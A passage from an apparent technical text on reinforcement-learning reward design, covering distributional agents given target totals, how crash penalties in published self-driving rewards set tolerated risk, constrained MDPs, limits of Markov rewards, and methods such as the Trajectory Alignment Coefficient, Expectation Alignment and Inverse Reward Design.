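for some constant α. It holds for −|x| with α = γ and for −x² with α = γ². It fails for a threshold away from zero, such as "x must exceed 1". Outcomes of 1.5 and 3 both pass that test, but if γ = 0.5 they shrink to 0.75 and 1.5, and only the second still passes.

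*Lipschitz continuity* limits how fast the score can change. There must be a constant L such that moving an outcome by a distance d changes its score by at most Ld. The function −|x| satisfies this with L = 1. The function −x² does not, because it gets steeper without limit, and neither does a threshold function, because it jumps.

| Goal | Limited runs, γ = 1 | Limited runs, γ < 1 | Endless runs, γ < 1 |
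| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected total, shortfall or distance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Range, with two stocks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Squared distance | Yes | Yes | Open |
| Chance that x > 0 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chance that x exceeds some other number | Yes | No | No |

"No" means the method fails in at least one environment, though it may work in others. Pires and colleagues prove that the first two conditions are necessary in this sense, but they don't know whether endless runs require Lipschitz continuity or only something weaker.

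### The coin that the agent never collects

One of their counterexamples has two states. In the first, the agent can either collect a coin worth 1, which moves it to the second state and ends the run, or wait, which earns nothing and keeps it in the first state. The goal is a total above 0, the stock starts at 0, and γ = 0.9.

Collecting the coin at once gives a total of 1, and waiting once before collecting it gives 0.9. Both totals succeed, so the two actions tie and the planner may select waiting. But waiting leaves the state and the stock unchanged, so a stationary policy that waits once will wait forever and fail with a total of 0.

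More rounds of planning don't help. After n rounds, the planner is still evaluating "wait n times, then collect", which gives 0.9ⁿ. This is always above 0, so the predicted chance of success stays at 1 while the policy's actual chance is 0. The totals approach 0, but the score drops only when the total is exactly 0, a jump that Lipschitz continuity rules out. If the goal were to get as close as possible to a total of 1, waiting once would miss by 0.1, so the planner would collect the coin immediately. Breaking ties in favour of collecting would also fix this example, but the threshold goal doesn't include a rule for ties.

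Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) remove this problem in *Decoupling Time and Risk* by assuming that the length of the run is known and letting the policy depend on the time as well as the state and stock. They plan backwards from the last step, so the policy can account for when the agent will have its last chance to collect the coin. They also prove that their method needs only indifference to mixtures, so it can handle thresholds away from zero. The state still grows, because it now includes the time.

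Another option is to split the stock in two. *Risk-Sensitive Q-Learning in Continuous Time with Application to Dynamic Portfolio Selection* (2025) describes a state with two extra numbers, one for the reward so far and one for the effect of the discount. Pires and colleagues suspect that such a state makes indifference to the discount unnecessary.

### One trained agent, many requested totals

The starting stock sets the target, so a designer can train one agent and then give it different totals to reach. Pires and colleagues tested this with a neural network called DηN, which takes the current stock and an image of the game as input and estimates the distribution of the remaining return for each action.

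Their first test used a four-by-four grid, where one corner gave a reward of 2 and another −1. The agent's goal was to minimise the expected distance from the requested total, with γ = 0.997. During training, each run began with a random stock between −10 and 10. The researchers trained 30 agents independently and tested each on eight requests. The agents averaged 6.95 when asked for 7, 3.00 when asked for 3, and −7.87 when asked for −8. The largest average miss was 0.15, for a request of −2.

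Some of these totals may be impossible to hit exactly with discounted rewards, so the researchers asked each agent to repeat totals it had just produced. Every repeat came within about 0.03 of the requested total. In a second grid, with γ = 0.5 and only the positive reward, the agents matched requests from 1 down to 0.06 to two decimal places by adjusting when they collected rewards. A reward of 2 adds 0.5 to the total if the agent collects it on its third move, the earliest possible, and 0.25 on its fourth.

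Pong is harder, because the agent has to control a paddle against an opponent and work from images of the screen. Each point won is worth 1 and each point lost −1. Again with γ = 0.997, the results over 12 independently trained agents were:

| Requested total | Average total | Average miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 2.26 | 1.74 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| 0 | −0.23 | 0.29 |
| −1 | −1.03 | 0.19 |
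| −2 | −2.06 | 0.18 |
| −4 | −3.97 | 0.14 |

The agents came close to every requested score except 4. Pires and colleagues believe that the training data had too few games with scores that high. The agents had no such trouble with −4, perhaps because losing points on purpose is easier than winning them.

The researchers trained the agent with a trick called *stock editing*, which replaces the recorded stocks with random ones before each update. The ball moves the same way whatever the agent's stock is, so the agent can learn from one recorded step what would have happened with any other stock. The researchers could not reproduce their results without stock editing.

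These totals are discounted, so asking for 2 doesn't quite mean asking to finish two points ahead. The agent acts 15 times a second, and a point won after ten seconds adds only about 0.64. After a minute it would add 0.07, too little to make up for an earlier mistake. The researchers therefore cut each game from 30 minutes to 25 seconds. They kept γ below 1 because agents of this type tend to perform badly without discounting.

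The experiments also tested exact targets rather than a closed interval. If a designer would accept any score within half a point of 2, an average miss of 0.15 isn't enough to work out how often the agent succeeds, because as many as 30 per cent of games could be off by half a point or more.

### A minimum total and a time limit

The test that came closest to using an acceptable range had only a lower limit. In another grid, the agent had to leave as quickly as possible without letting its total fall below a minimum. The nearest exit was three moves away, but each move towards it subtracted 2 from the total. A second exit was five moves away, and moving towards it subtracted nothing. The agent could also add 1 to its total per step by standing in a corner. Its score fell by 1 for each step and by a weight w for each unit the total was below the minimum.

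| Minimum total | Steps needed | Average steps, w = 50 | Average steps, w = 500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 10 | 10.8 | 13.0 |
| 1 | 8 | 11.6 | 11.8 |
| 0 | 5 | 5.9 | 12.1 |
| −2 | 5 | 5.4 | 6.8 |
| −6 | 3 | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| −7 | 3 | 3.4 | 6.0 |

An agent that planned perfectly would behave almost identically under both weights. The trained agents were slower under the larger weight and collected more than they needed. With a minimum of 0, their average final total was 0.20 when w was 50 and 1.73 when w was 500. Pires and colleagues suggest that the weight magnifies small errors in the agent's estimates, so a small estimated chance of falling short outweighs several wasted steps. A designer who raises the penalty to enforce a limit may therefore get an agent that stays further from it than necessary.

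### Turning the goal back into a reward

A designer who has chosen f can often convert it into an ordinary reward on the enlarged state. Pires and colleagues prove that this works when f satisfies the discount condition. For endless runs, f must also be Lipschitz, and for limited runs the new rewards must have a bounded average size. The reward for a step is then the change that it makes to the score:

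R̃ = f(c + r) − f(c)

The new discount factor is the α from the discount condition. The reward is the improvement reward from the defence of the reward hypothesis, with the stock instead of the whole history, so an agent that maximises it also maximises the average of f. Researchers had already used the same construction for rewards that relieve needs such as hunger.

For a range of two to three coins, scored by distance outside the range, the rewards are:

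| Coin | Score before | Score after | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| Second | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fourth | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The last coin in the chest game therefore gives a reward of 1 if the chest held one coin and −1 if it held three. An ordinary learning algorithm can use this reward without storing any distributions.

The designer still has to supply the target, the function f and a counter that the agent can see. If the counter records coins picked up but the designer cares about coins kept, the agent will steer the wrong total into the range. The agent is still a maximiser, like the cauldron robot, so it will accept any harm that f leaves out if doing so makes the expected miss slightly smaller.

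Some goals cannot be expressed as a reward, even on the enlarged state. Suppose the designer accepts a policy only if it is certain to finish with at least two coins, and considers all other policies equally bad. An average reward can't express this because it can't treat a 99.99 per cent chance of success as no better than no chance. Distributional dynamic programming can still handle the goal in runs of limited length without discounting, because the distribution it stores shows whether there is any chance of finishing with fewer than two coins. But if no policy is certain to succeed, all policies count as equally bad, and the agent has no reason to choose one that succeeds 99.99 per cent of the time.

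## A self-driving car rewarded for progress and penalised for crashes

The designer of a self-driving car would accept any trip that reaches its destination without a crash. When the roads are too dangerous, she would also accept the car staying parked. Every drive carries some chance of a crash, so she has to decide how small that chance must be. Researchers who train driving agents in simulators usually add up rewards for progress and penalties for crashes. The sizes of these rewards and penalties determine how much risk is acceptable, even if nobody considered that when choosing them.

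### How much risk a penalty allows

Suppose a successful trip earns 1, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −c, with no other rewards and γ = 1. If the car crashes with probability q when it drives, then

V(drive) = (1 − q) × 1 − q × c = 1 − q(1 + c)

This is above 0 as long as q is below 1/(1 + c). With c = 9, the agent will set off unless it expects to crash on more than one trip in ten.

| Penalty for a crash | Highest crash risk the agent accepts |
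| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 2 |
| 9 | 1 in 10 |
| 99 | 1 in 100 |
| 999,999 | 1 in a million |

The probability at which driving and parking are equally good is an *indifference point*. It works like the gamble that set the value of a late parcel, and it assumes the continuity axiom. A designer can also choose the risk first and use the formula to calculate c.

### What published rewards tolerate

Few researchers seem to have done that calculation. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten of them closely. Only one of the ten described its task completely, so they wrote to the papers' authors. For nine of the ten, they could estimate the return of three trips: one that goes well until the car crashes halfway, one in which the car never leaves its parking space, and one that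 succeeds.

Almost anyone would rank success first, parking second and the crash last. Seven of the nine reward functions score the crash higher than parking. One of the seven, which came with the 2017 driving simulator CARLA, gives 1 point for each metre of progress, and subtracts 2 if the car is fully in the wrong lane and 0.00002 if the collision damage is total. Another, from 2020, penalises the car for driving below a target speed, so parking loses points until time runs out. The other two, a 2018 reward for crossing an intersection and a 2019 reward for driving through crowds, rank the trips correctly.

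| Reward | Crash halfway | Parked | Success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CARLA | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Target speed | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| Intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Crowds | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

(For the crowd reward, the appendix by Knox and colleagues prints −515.71 for a crash. This looks like a slip, since their stated formula gives about −2,342, which also fits their final result.)

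An agent that maximises the CARLA reward won't crash on purpose if it can complete the trip, because success is worth twice as much. The wrong ranking matters when no safe drive is available. On sheet ice, for example, the agent would set off even if it were certain to crash halfway. The reward therefore fails even range realisation.

The intersection reward subtracts 10 for a crash, adds 1 for success and subtracts 0.01 for each step of a fifth of a second. A parked car loses 1 point before the 20-second limit. At the indifference point, the chance of success p satisfies

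−1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p)

so p = 0.835, and the agent accepts a crash on one trip in six. If parking cost nothing, the limit would be about one in fourteen. A small time penalty, which designers add to discourage dawdling, more than doubles the tolerated risk. The crowd reward tolerates one crash in 26 trips.

Knox and colleagues converted these figures into distances, getting 0.11 km per crash for the intersection reward and 1.02 km for the crowd reward. They compared these with a rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. Under even the stricter reward, a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as those drivers would be acceptable.

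The exact ratio is imprecise. Knox and colleagues had to assume speeds and route lengths, a crowded 40-metre map is more dangerous than an average stretch of road, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing game. But such errors are unlikely to account for a factor of 2,000.

One practical reason to keep the crash penalty small is that an untrained agent crashes constantly, so a large penalty may teach it to stay parked and learn nothing more. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a better policy, or raising the penalty during training until it reaches its true value. Most designers adjust the reward until the agent learns something satisfactory. All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had worked this way, and Knox reports in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* that 92 per cent of 24 experts had designed their latest reward by trial and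 error. Trial and error tends to find a penalty that suits a particular learning algorithm, which may be far from the penalty that matches the risk people would accept.

Knox and colleagues propose expressing every outcome in money instead. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million. If a trip is worth $10 and every crash kills one person, the agent should accept a crash on at most one trip in about 1.16 million. Some learning programs clip rewards to a fixed range, which can shrink the crash penalty. If the range is −1 to 1, a penalty of 1,000,000 becomes 1, and the agent accepts a crash on every second trip.

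More recent rewards can be just as lenient. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives 100 for arriving and −50 for a collision. If parking scores 0, an agent trained on those two terms alone would accept up to a two-in-three chance of crashing, though the paper also sets a separate limit on cost. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 for success, −10 for hitting a vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. By the same calculation, an agent would accept up to a 62.5 per cent chance of hitting a pedestrian. The reward also has terms for speed and progress, which favour moving over parking and would probably raise this figure.

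### Stating the limit directly

A designer can avoid choosing c by writing down the limit itself. A *constrained MDP* gives each transition a cost as well as a reward. Let the cost be 1 for a crash, which ends the trip, and 0 otherwise. The expected total cost of a policy, J_c(π), is then its chance of crashing on a trip. If J_r(π) is its expected return from the ordinary rewards and d is the limit, the task is

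maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

The most common method, according to *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), combines the two totals using a number λ ≥ 0, the *Lagrange multiplier*:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

The agent looks for a policy that makes L large while the algorithm adjusts λ. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that λ rises when the cost exceeds the limit and falls once the policy is safe enough. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes λ as the "price" of violating the constraint. λ does the same job as c, but the algorithm finds its value from the limit.

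Suppose the car picks one of two driving styles at the start of each trip, and the limit is 2 crashes in 10,000 trips.

| Style | Reward per trip, before any crash penalty | Crashes per 10,000 trips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Careful | 6 | 1 |
| Fast | 10 | 5 |

Driving fast earns 4 more reward per trip than driving carefully but adds 4 crashes per 10,000 trips, so the two styles score the same when the penalty for a crash is 10,000. The agent always drives fast if the penalty is smaller and always drives carefully if it is larger. The best policy within the limit is to drive fast on a random quarter of trips, for an average reward of 7. A fixed penalty of 10,000 would not reliably produce this policy, because every mixture of the two styles would score the same, including driving fast on every trip.

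The agent crashes as often as the limit allows, because each crash lets it gain some reward. If the designer wrote "at most 2" but would have preferred 1, the agent will crash twice.

The limit also applies only to the average. Suppose one trip in twenty takes place in fog, and the car crashes 20 times per 10,000 trips in fog and once per 10,000 on other trips. The overall rate is 1.95 per 10,000, which is within the limit, but passengers in fog face ten times the risk the designer wrote down. A single multiplier can't prevent this, because it applies the same penalty to every crash.

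*A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) describes a method whose multiplier depends on the state, so it can be higher in fog. Another method replaces an unsafe action with the closest one a model predicts is safe, much like the shield on the insulin controller. Even a separate limit for every state restricts only the expected cost from that state, so some trips will still end in a crash.

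A strict limit can also be more rigid than the designer wants. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a mining company that treats its contracts as unbreakable, although its managers would break one for a high enough pay-off. Similarly, a car with a fixed limit on crash risk will not exceed it even slightly to get a dying passenger to hospital.

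### Goals that one Markov reward cannot express

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that no single reward can reproduce the constrained task, except in trivial cases. Like Subramani and colleagues, they require the reward to rank all policies correctly, not just identify the best one. They study three kinds of task.

A *multi-objective* task has several rewards and a rule for combining them. One Markov reward can reproduce the resulting ranking of policies only if some weighted sum of the rewards does. The crash limit fails this condition. As the share of fast trips rises from zero to a quarter, the policy moves up the designer's ranking. Beyond a quarter, it breaks the limit and drops below where it started. Under a single reward, the policy's value changes linearly from that of careful driving to that of fast driving, so it can't rise and then fall.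 The exceptions are when the limit makes no difference, because every policy meets it or none does, and when both rewards already rank all policies identically.

In a *risk-sensitive* task, a gamble is worth less than its average. Skalse and Abate give the example of preferring a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, which averages 5.5. Maximising the expected square root of the return would give this preference, since √5 is 2.24 and half of √11 is 1.66. But they prove that if two Markov rewards rank all conceivable trajectories identically and γ is at least 0.5, one reward's return must be a positive multiple of the other's plus a constant. So no Markov reward can have a return equal to the square root of another reward's return.

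If a designer values coins at the square root of their total, without discounting, the first coin adds 1 and the second adds only 0.41. The reward for a coin therefore has to depend on how many the agent already has. This difficulty doesn't arise when the only reward comes at the end of the run, as with the cauldron, because the designer can set that reward to any number.

A *modal* task, such as "always be able to return to the start", depends on what the agent could do as well as what it does. On a given map, a designer can penalise the car for entering any street from which there is no way back. If the city reverses a one-way street, some of those penalties will be in the wrong place. Skalse and Abate prove that each environment has a suitable reward, but that no ordinary reward works in all of them unless the task doesn't really depend on what the agent could do. They regard separate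 penalties for every map as a poor solution, since reinforcement learning is supposed to work in environments that the designer doesn't know in detail.

These standards are demanding. A Markov reward can always make one chosen deterministic policy optimal, if that is all the task requires. These results would be less worrying for a designer who could count on training to find the optimum.

### Is one number enough?

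In *Reward is enough*, Silver and colleagues wrote that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They regarded methods for handling several objectives as solutions to special cases. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* that the single reward is the special case, because it is a list of rewards with only one entry.

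A mathematical objection to weighted sums is that they can miss good compromises. Suppose a car has three driving styles, which score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for speed and comfort. For any weights that add up to 1, the third style has a weighted score of 4, and the better of the other two scores at least 5. The agent will therefore never choose the third style, though a passenger who wants some speed and some comfort would.

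The objection holds only if each trip has to balance speed and comfort. If only the average has to be balanced, the car can toss a coin between the first two styles and average 5 for speed and 5 for comfort, which beats the compromise on both. Vamplew and colleagues (2024) describe this as the difference between applying a utility function to the average outcome and applying it to each run before averaging.

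When each trip matters individually, rewarding each step's improvement in utility can still work, as long as the state records the speed and comfort so far. Silver and colleagues are therefore largely right if a reward may use such a record, while Vamplew and colleagues are right about Markov rewards on the original state. Neither kind of reward can express a strict "safety first" goal.

The practical objections are harder to answer. Vamplew and colleagues point out that a self-driving car has to trade off travel time, energy use and harm, and that its engineers may not be the right people to choose the trade-off. Unlike an agent that receives only the weighted sum, an agent that learns a separate value for each objective can adapt quickly when someone changes the weights, and can report which trade-off it made.

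The car still has to choose one action, and the framework that Vamplew and colleagues propose also uses a utility function to turn several numbers into one. Keeping the numbers separate only delays the choice of c, though it can let a regulator make that choice instead of an engineer. Knox and colleagues note that their checks apply to the later choice too.

### A wide band of acceptable weights

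Perhaps the weights don't need to be exact. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher in AI safety, imagines an AI that maximises a mixture of two utilities, one for satisfying a person's preferences and one for her pleasure:

U = q × U_preferences + (1 − q) × U_pleasure

Armstrong expects values of q from 5 to 95 per cent to give very different futures, none of them disastrous. If q were near 0, people would be happy but have no say in anything, and if it were near 1, they might get everything they chose and be miserable. One critic asked why 5 per cent isn't already too close to 0, arguing that if preferences were what mattered, halving their satisfaction could be as bad as a 50 per cent chance of losing everything. Armstrong answered that human values are too loosely defined for any one q to be correct, and conceded that his argument was imprecise.

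If a designer gives weight w to avoiding crashes and 1 − w to completing trips, a crash has a reward of −w and a completed trip has a reward of 1 − w. The highest crash risk that the agent accepts is then 1 − w. Across Armstrong's band of weights, from 0.05 to 0.95, this limit falls from 95 per cent to 5 per cent, which is too high for a road throughout. A limit of one in a million needs a weight of 0.999999, which is at the extreme he advises avoiding.

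If the designer first makes the unit of crash harm a million times larger, the same band of weights corresponds to crash rates from one in about 53,000 trips to one in 19 million, and she might accept all of them. A wide band of weights can therefore be safe, but only after someone has chosen sensible units, and choosing them is much the same problem as choosing c.

The strength of Armstrong's argument also depends on which compromises are available. Suppose an agent divides a budget between two goals. If each goal's utility is proportional to its share, the agent gives everything to the goal with the larger weight, so a goal with a weight of 45 per cent gets nothing. If utility is the logarithm of the share, a goal with a weight of 5 per cent gets 5 per cent of the budget. Armstrong's argument is much stronger in the second case. He also suggests a smoothed version of maximising the lowest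 utility, which would protect the neglected goal. But by Skalse and Abate's first result, a single Markov reward generally cannot express a rule like that.

### Scoring a reward against people's rankings

Checking three trips by hand finds gross errors. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn the idea into a score, the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. A person ranks pairs of trajectories, or of gambles between them, and the reward function ranks the same pairs by expected return. If there are no ties, the score is

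(pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs

It ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Potential-based shaping doesn't change it, as long as the trajectories in each pair have the same distribution of starting states.

In the driving example, success earns 10, parking 0 and a crash −50. A gamble with a 90 per cent chance of success and a 10 per cent chance of a crash has an expected return of 4, so it ranks above parking under this reward. A person would probably rank it below parking. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs, so the score is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

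The score gives every pair the same weight, so it can't show that the one error concerns a potentially fatal risk. A perfect score can also mislead. If a crash earned −100, the gamble would be worth −1 and all six pairs would agree, but the agent would still accept a crash on one trip in eleven. To test a limit of one in a million, the designer has to include gambles with odds close to that, which people may find hard to judge.

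The coefficient helped people choose between reward functions in a study of 11 practitioners. They picked the one that trained better agents 65 per cent of the time when they saw only the reward functions, and 93 per cent of the time when they also saw the coefficient. The task was a small grid world, and the "expert" ranking came from the task's own performance measure.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) set a harder test, in which 11 practitioners tuned eight reward weights for landing a simulated spacecraft. One of the researchers had served as the expert by ranking pairs of video clips. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time if the practitioner had seen the score and 20 per cent if not. With only six people in one group and five in the other, the size of the gap is very uncertain. Agents trained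 on the simulator's default reward landed on the pad 100 per cent of the time. Even with the score, people adjusted their weights 44 times on average.

The researchers therefore built a smooth version of the coefficient that a program can maximise directly, and used it to learn rewards for the racing game Gran Turismo 7. The game's default reward gives overtaking and avoiding collisions a weight of 0.5 each.

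| Style in the rankings | Learned weight for overtaking | Learned penalty for collisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aggressive | 2.7 | Near 0 |
| Timid | 0 | 2.4 |

The timid agents had fewer collisions than agents trained on the default reward and finished further back. The aggressive agents had more collisions but did not finish significantly higher. Collisions counted as successes in the rankings for the aggressive style, so the program removed the penalty for them. The program would follow a ranking just as closely if it were based on a mistaken belief.

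## A supervisor who is wrong about which switch is safe

A designer who knows exactly which outcome she wants can still write the wrong reward if she is mistaken about what the agent's actions do. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) illustrate this in *Expectation Alignment* with a world of three states. The agent starts in front of two switches. One takes it to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, and it can do nothing more in either. Its supervisor wants it to end up safe, but she mistakes each switch for the other.

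| Switch | Where she thinks it leads | Where it leads | Her reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left | Safe | Unsafe | 1 |
| Right | Unsafe | Safe | 0 |

In this example a reward depends only on a state and an action. The agent takes no action in an end state, so the supervisor can only reward the press itself. The optimal policy presses the left switch both in her model, where the agent ends safely, and in the real world, where it ends up in the unsafe state. V*(start) is 1 in both cases, so the mistake can't be detected from the value function.

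A reward of 0 for left and 1 for right would take the agent to the safe state, but the supervisor would reject it because she believes it leads to the unsafe one. She would reject every other reward that leads to the safe state for the same reason.

### Expectations about outcomes

Mechergui and Sreedharan's framework, *Expectation Alignment*, separates what the supervisor wants from the reward she writes. It uses two models of the environment, hers and the agent's, which may differ in actions, transition probabilities and discount factors. It treats the agent's model as correct.

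An *expectation* consists of a set of states, a comparison sign and a number k between 0 and 1. It limits how often a policy may visit those states, measured by discounted visit counts like those in Alice's linear programme. Here the supervisor has two expectations: visits to the safe state must be above 0, and visits to the unsafe state must equal 0. Together they define an acceptable set of policies, much as Miura's floors do. Three definitions follow:

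- A reward is *human-sufficient* if every policy that she thinks the agent might choose under it meets all her expectations in her model.
- A human-sufficient reward is *misspecified* if at least one policy that is optimal in the agent's model breaks at least one expectation there.
- A policy is *expectation-aligned* if it meets all her expectations in the agent's model.

Besides confusion about switches, these definitions cover a supervisor who wrongly predicts which policy the agent will choose, or who misjudges whether a policy meets an expectation, since people handle probabilities badly. Mechergui and Sreedharan leave out slips such as a bug in the reward code.

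The supervisor could avoid some of this trouble by telling the agent her expectations directly. But a list of states can be much longer than a few lines of reward code, and she would probably leave out states she thinks the agent can't reach. For example, if she believes a robot can't jump, she probably won't tell it to stay off the table.

### Could any reward work?

Mechergui and Sreedharan use the switches to prove that, for some pairs of models, every human-sufficient reward is misspecified. The result is almost a mirror image of Abel and colleagues' result about one reward for two worlds. In that result, the reward could depend only on states, and the list concerned actions.

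The example relies on rewarding the agent for pressing a particular switch. If the reward can depend on the next state, the supervisor can give a reward of 1 for reaching the safe state, and the agent will get there whichever switch leads to it. Mechergui and Sreedharan assign rewards to states in their experiments, so the two-switch proof doesn't apply to those experiments.

The conflict can return if her expectations include limits on risk. Suppose she accepts up to a 10 per cent chance of the unsafe state, and the agent makes a single choice:

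| Choice | Her model: safe / unsafe | Agent's model: safe / unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left | 30% / 10% | 10% / 0% |
| Right | 0% / 0% | 80% / 20% |
| Wait | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

Only left is acceptable in either model. Let the reward be 1 in the safe state, −c in the unsafe state and 0 in any other state. In the supervisor's model, left beats waiting only if 0.3 − 0.1c is above 0, so c must be below 3. In the agent's model, left beats right only if 0.1 is above 0.8 − 0.2c, so c must be above 3.5. No value of c satisfies both conditions, even though the reward now depends on outcomes.

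### Working back from the reward

Mechergui and Sreedharan's agent tries to recover the supervisor's expectations rather than a corrected reward, because the expectations mean the same thing in both models. Their algorithm assumes that the agent knows the supervisor's model and that the supervisor expects it to choose a policy that is optimal in that model. The algorithm handles only *goal states*, which the agent must visit, and *forbidden states*, which it must never visit.

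People often write hints about strategy into a reward and ignore states they consider unavoidable or impossible, so we can't simply treat high-reward states as goals and low-reward states as forbidden. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a related error in rewards learned from human judgements. If people rate a state partly by what it leads to, the learned reward mixes means with ends, and even a slight mixture can produce severe misalignment.

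The algorithm looks at behaviour instead:

1. Find the optimal value V* of the supervisor's reward in her model.
2. List every state that no optimal policy visits in her model. All forbidden states must be on this list, because she would have rejected a reward that might lead the agent into one.
3. List every state that all optimal policies visit in her model. All goal states must be on this list, for the same reason.
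4. In the agent's model, look for a policy that visits every possible goal and avoids every possible forbidden state. If there is none, find the policy with the smallest total violation.
5. If nothing is violated, follow the policy. Otherwise, ask the supervisor about the states where a violation occurs: "do I need to avoid s?" or "do I need to visit s′?"
6. Turn each "yes" into a strict requirement, drop each state that gets a "no", and return to step 4. Stop if no policy can meet the strict requirements.

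Linear programmes carry out steps 2 to 4. To test a state for the forbidden list, the programme fixes the policy's value at V* and adds a bonus for visiting the state. If the best solution still never visits it, the state goes on the list. To test a possible goal, the programme fixes the value at V* and bans visits to the state. If there is no solution, every optimal policy must visit it. (The constraint printed for goals in step 4 requires visits to be at least 0, which is always true. A working version needs a small positive minimum.)

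In the two-switch example, every optimal policy in the supervisor's model visits the start and the safe state, and none visits the unsafe state. In the agent's model, pressing the right switch meets these requirements, so the agent presses it without asking anything, even though the supervisor's reward for this is 0.

Suppose the right switch leads to the safe state through a corridor that isn't on any optimal route in her model. The corridor is on the forbidden list, so the agent can't reach the safe state without breaking a requirement. The agent might ask whether it needs to avoid the corridor. If she says no, it goes through. If she says yes and confirms that it must reach the safe state, it reports that there is no solution.

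Once the agent starts planning in its own model, it doesn't use the written reward or maximise anything else the supervisor wrote, so it may take a slow route if that route violates nothing. A goal counts as met if the agent has any positive chance of reaching it, or in practice a chance above the small minimum. A supervisor who wanted the agent to arrive nearly every time would need a stronger expectation than this algorithm supports.

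An appendix relaxes the assumption that the supervisor expects optimal behaviour. It gives each policy a probability proportional to exp(βV), so better policies are more likely, but she also considers worse ones. A state is then a possible goal if at least one sufficiently likely policy visits it, and possibly forbidden if at least one such policy avoids it. This makes both lists longer, which will tend to lead to more questions.

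### Results in five grid worlds

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm in five kinds of grid world, with four sizes of each and five random layouts per size. In one world the supervisor didn't know about a moving walkway, and in the others she was wrong about obstacles, doors, puddles or the paths through a maze. The agent had to reach a goal and avoid some randomly chosen squares. A program answered the agent's questions by looking up the truth.

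They compared it with two other methods. *Minimax-regret querying*, a 2018 method that asks about possible side effects, failed to solve a single problem within 30 minutes. The other was a modified version of inverse reward design, which gave a high reward to every possible goal and a negative reward to every possibly forbidden state, then maximised the total. These are the averages for the largest grids:

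| World | Questions asked | Time (seconds) | Expectations broken by modified inverse reward design |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walkway, 11×11 | 14.3 | 139 | 3.6 |
| Obstacles, 11×11 | 11.8 | 135 | 6.0 |
| Four rooms, 12×12 | 4.4 | 225 | 1.0 |
| Puddle, 11×11 | 2.4 | 133 | 1.3 |
| Maze, 9×9 | 7.5 | 35 | 1.4 |

Mechergui and Sreedharan's algorithm asks few questions for grids of 81 to 144 squares. By design, it breaks no expectations as long as the agent has the right model of the supervisor and she answers correctly. The experiments guaranteed both conditions, so they measure how much asking and computing the method needs, but not how well it would work with real people.

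The comparison is also weak evidence about inverse reward design itself, because the modified version skipped the original method's central probability calculation and couldn't ask questions. The modified version took less than a second per problem, but it had to trade one expectation against another in a single sum.

### Inverse reward design and the lava

The original method comes from *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), which proposed that an agent should treat a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, interpreted in light of the environment she had in mind. The paper compares this to ordinary conversation, where "some of the apples are red" suggests that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so.

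In their example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her training map has no lava, so she doesn't think to penalise it. The robot later meets lava on the shortest route and, if it takes her reward literally, drives into it.

The method describes a trajectory by its features, such as the number of squares of each terrain, and gives each feature a weight. Let w̃ be the weights that the designer wrote, M̃ the training environment and w a guess at the weights she really wants. The probability of that guess is

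P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β wᵀφ̃) / Z̃(w)

P(w) is the probability of the guess w before the robot sees the reward. φ̃ is the average count of each feature when the robot follows the written reward in training, so wᵀφ̃ measures how good that behaviour would be if w were correct. β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Z̃(w) adds up the same exponential for every reward she could have written, so a guess becomes more likely if her reward did well compared with the alternatives.

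The training map has no lava, so the lava count is 0 under every reward she could have written. The lava weight is therefore multiplied by 0 in both wᵀφ̃ and Z̃(w), and the written reward provides no evidence about it. If the robot initially considered lava weights of −10, 0 and 10 equally likely, independent of the other weights, it still does after seeing the written reward.

This uncertainty alone wouldn't keep the robot out of the lava. The average of the three weights is 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward would drive through the lava to save a few steps. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot choose the trajectory with the best worst case over a sample of likely weights. In the worst case, each lava square counts as −10, so the robot goes around.

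They tested this on maps where 5 per cent of the squares were lava. The robot reliably avoided lava when its features identified each terrain. It did less well when the reward depended on a classifier that had been trained only on dirt, grass and targets and sometimes mistook lava for a target. The researchers also pointed out that a robot this cautious would avoid an unexpected pot of gold. They expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be key to solving this.

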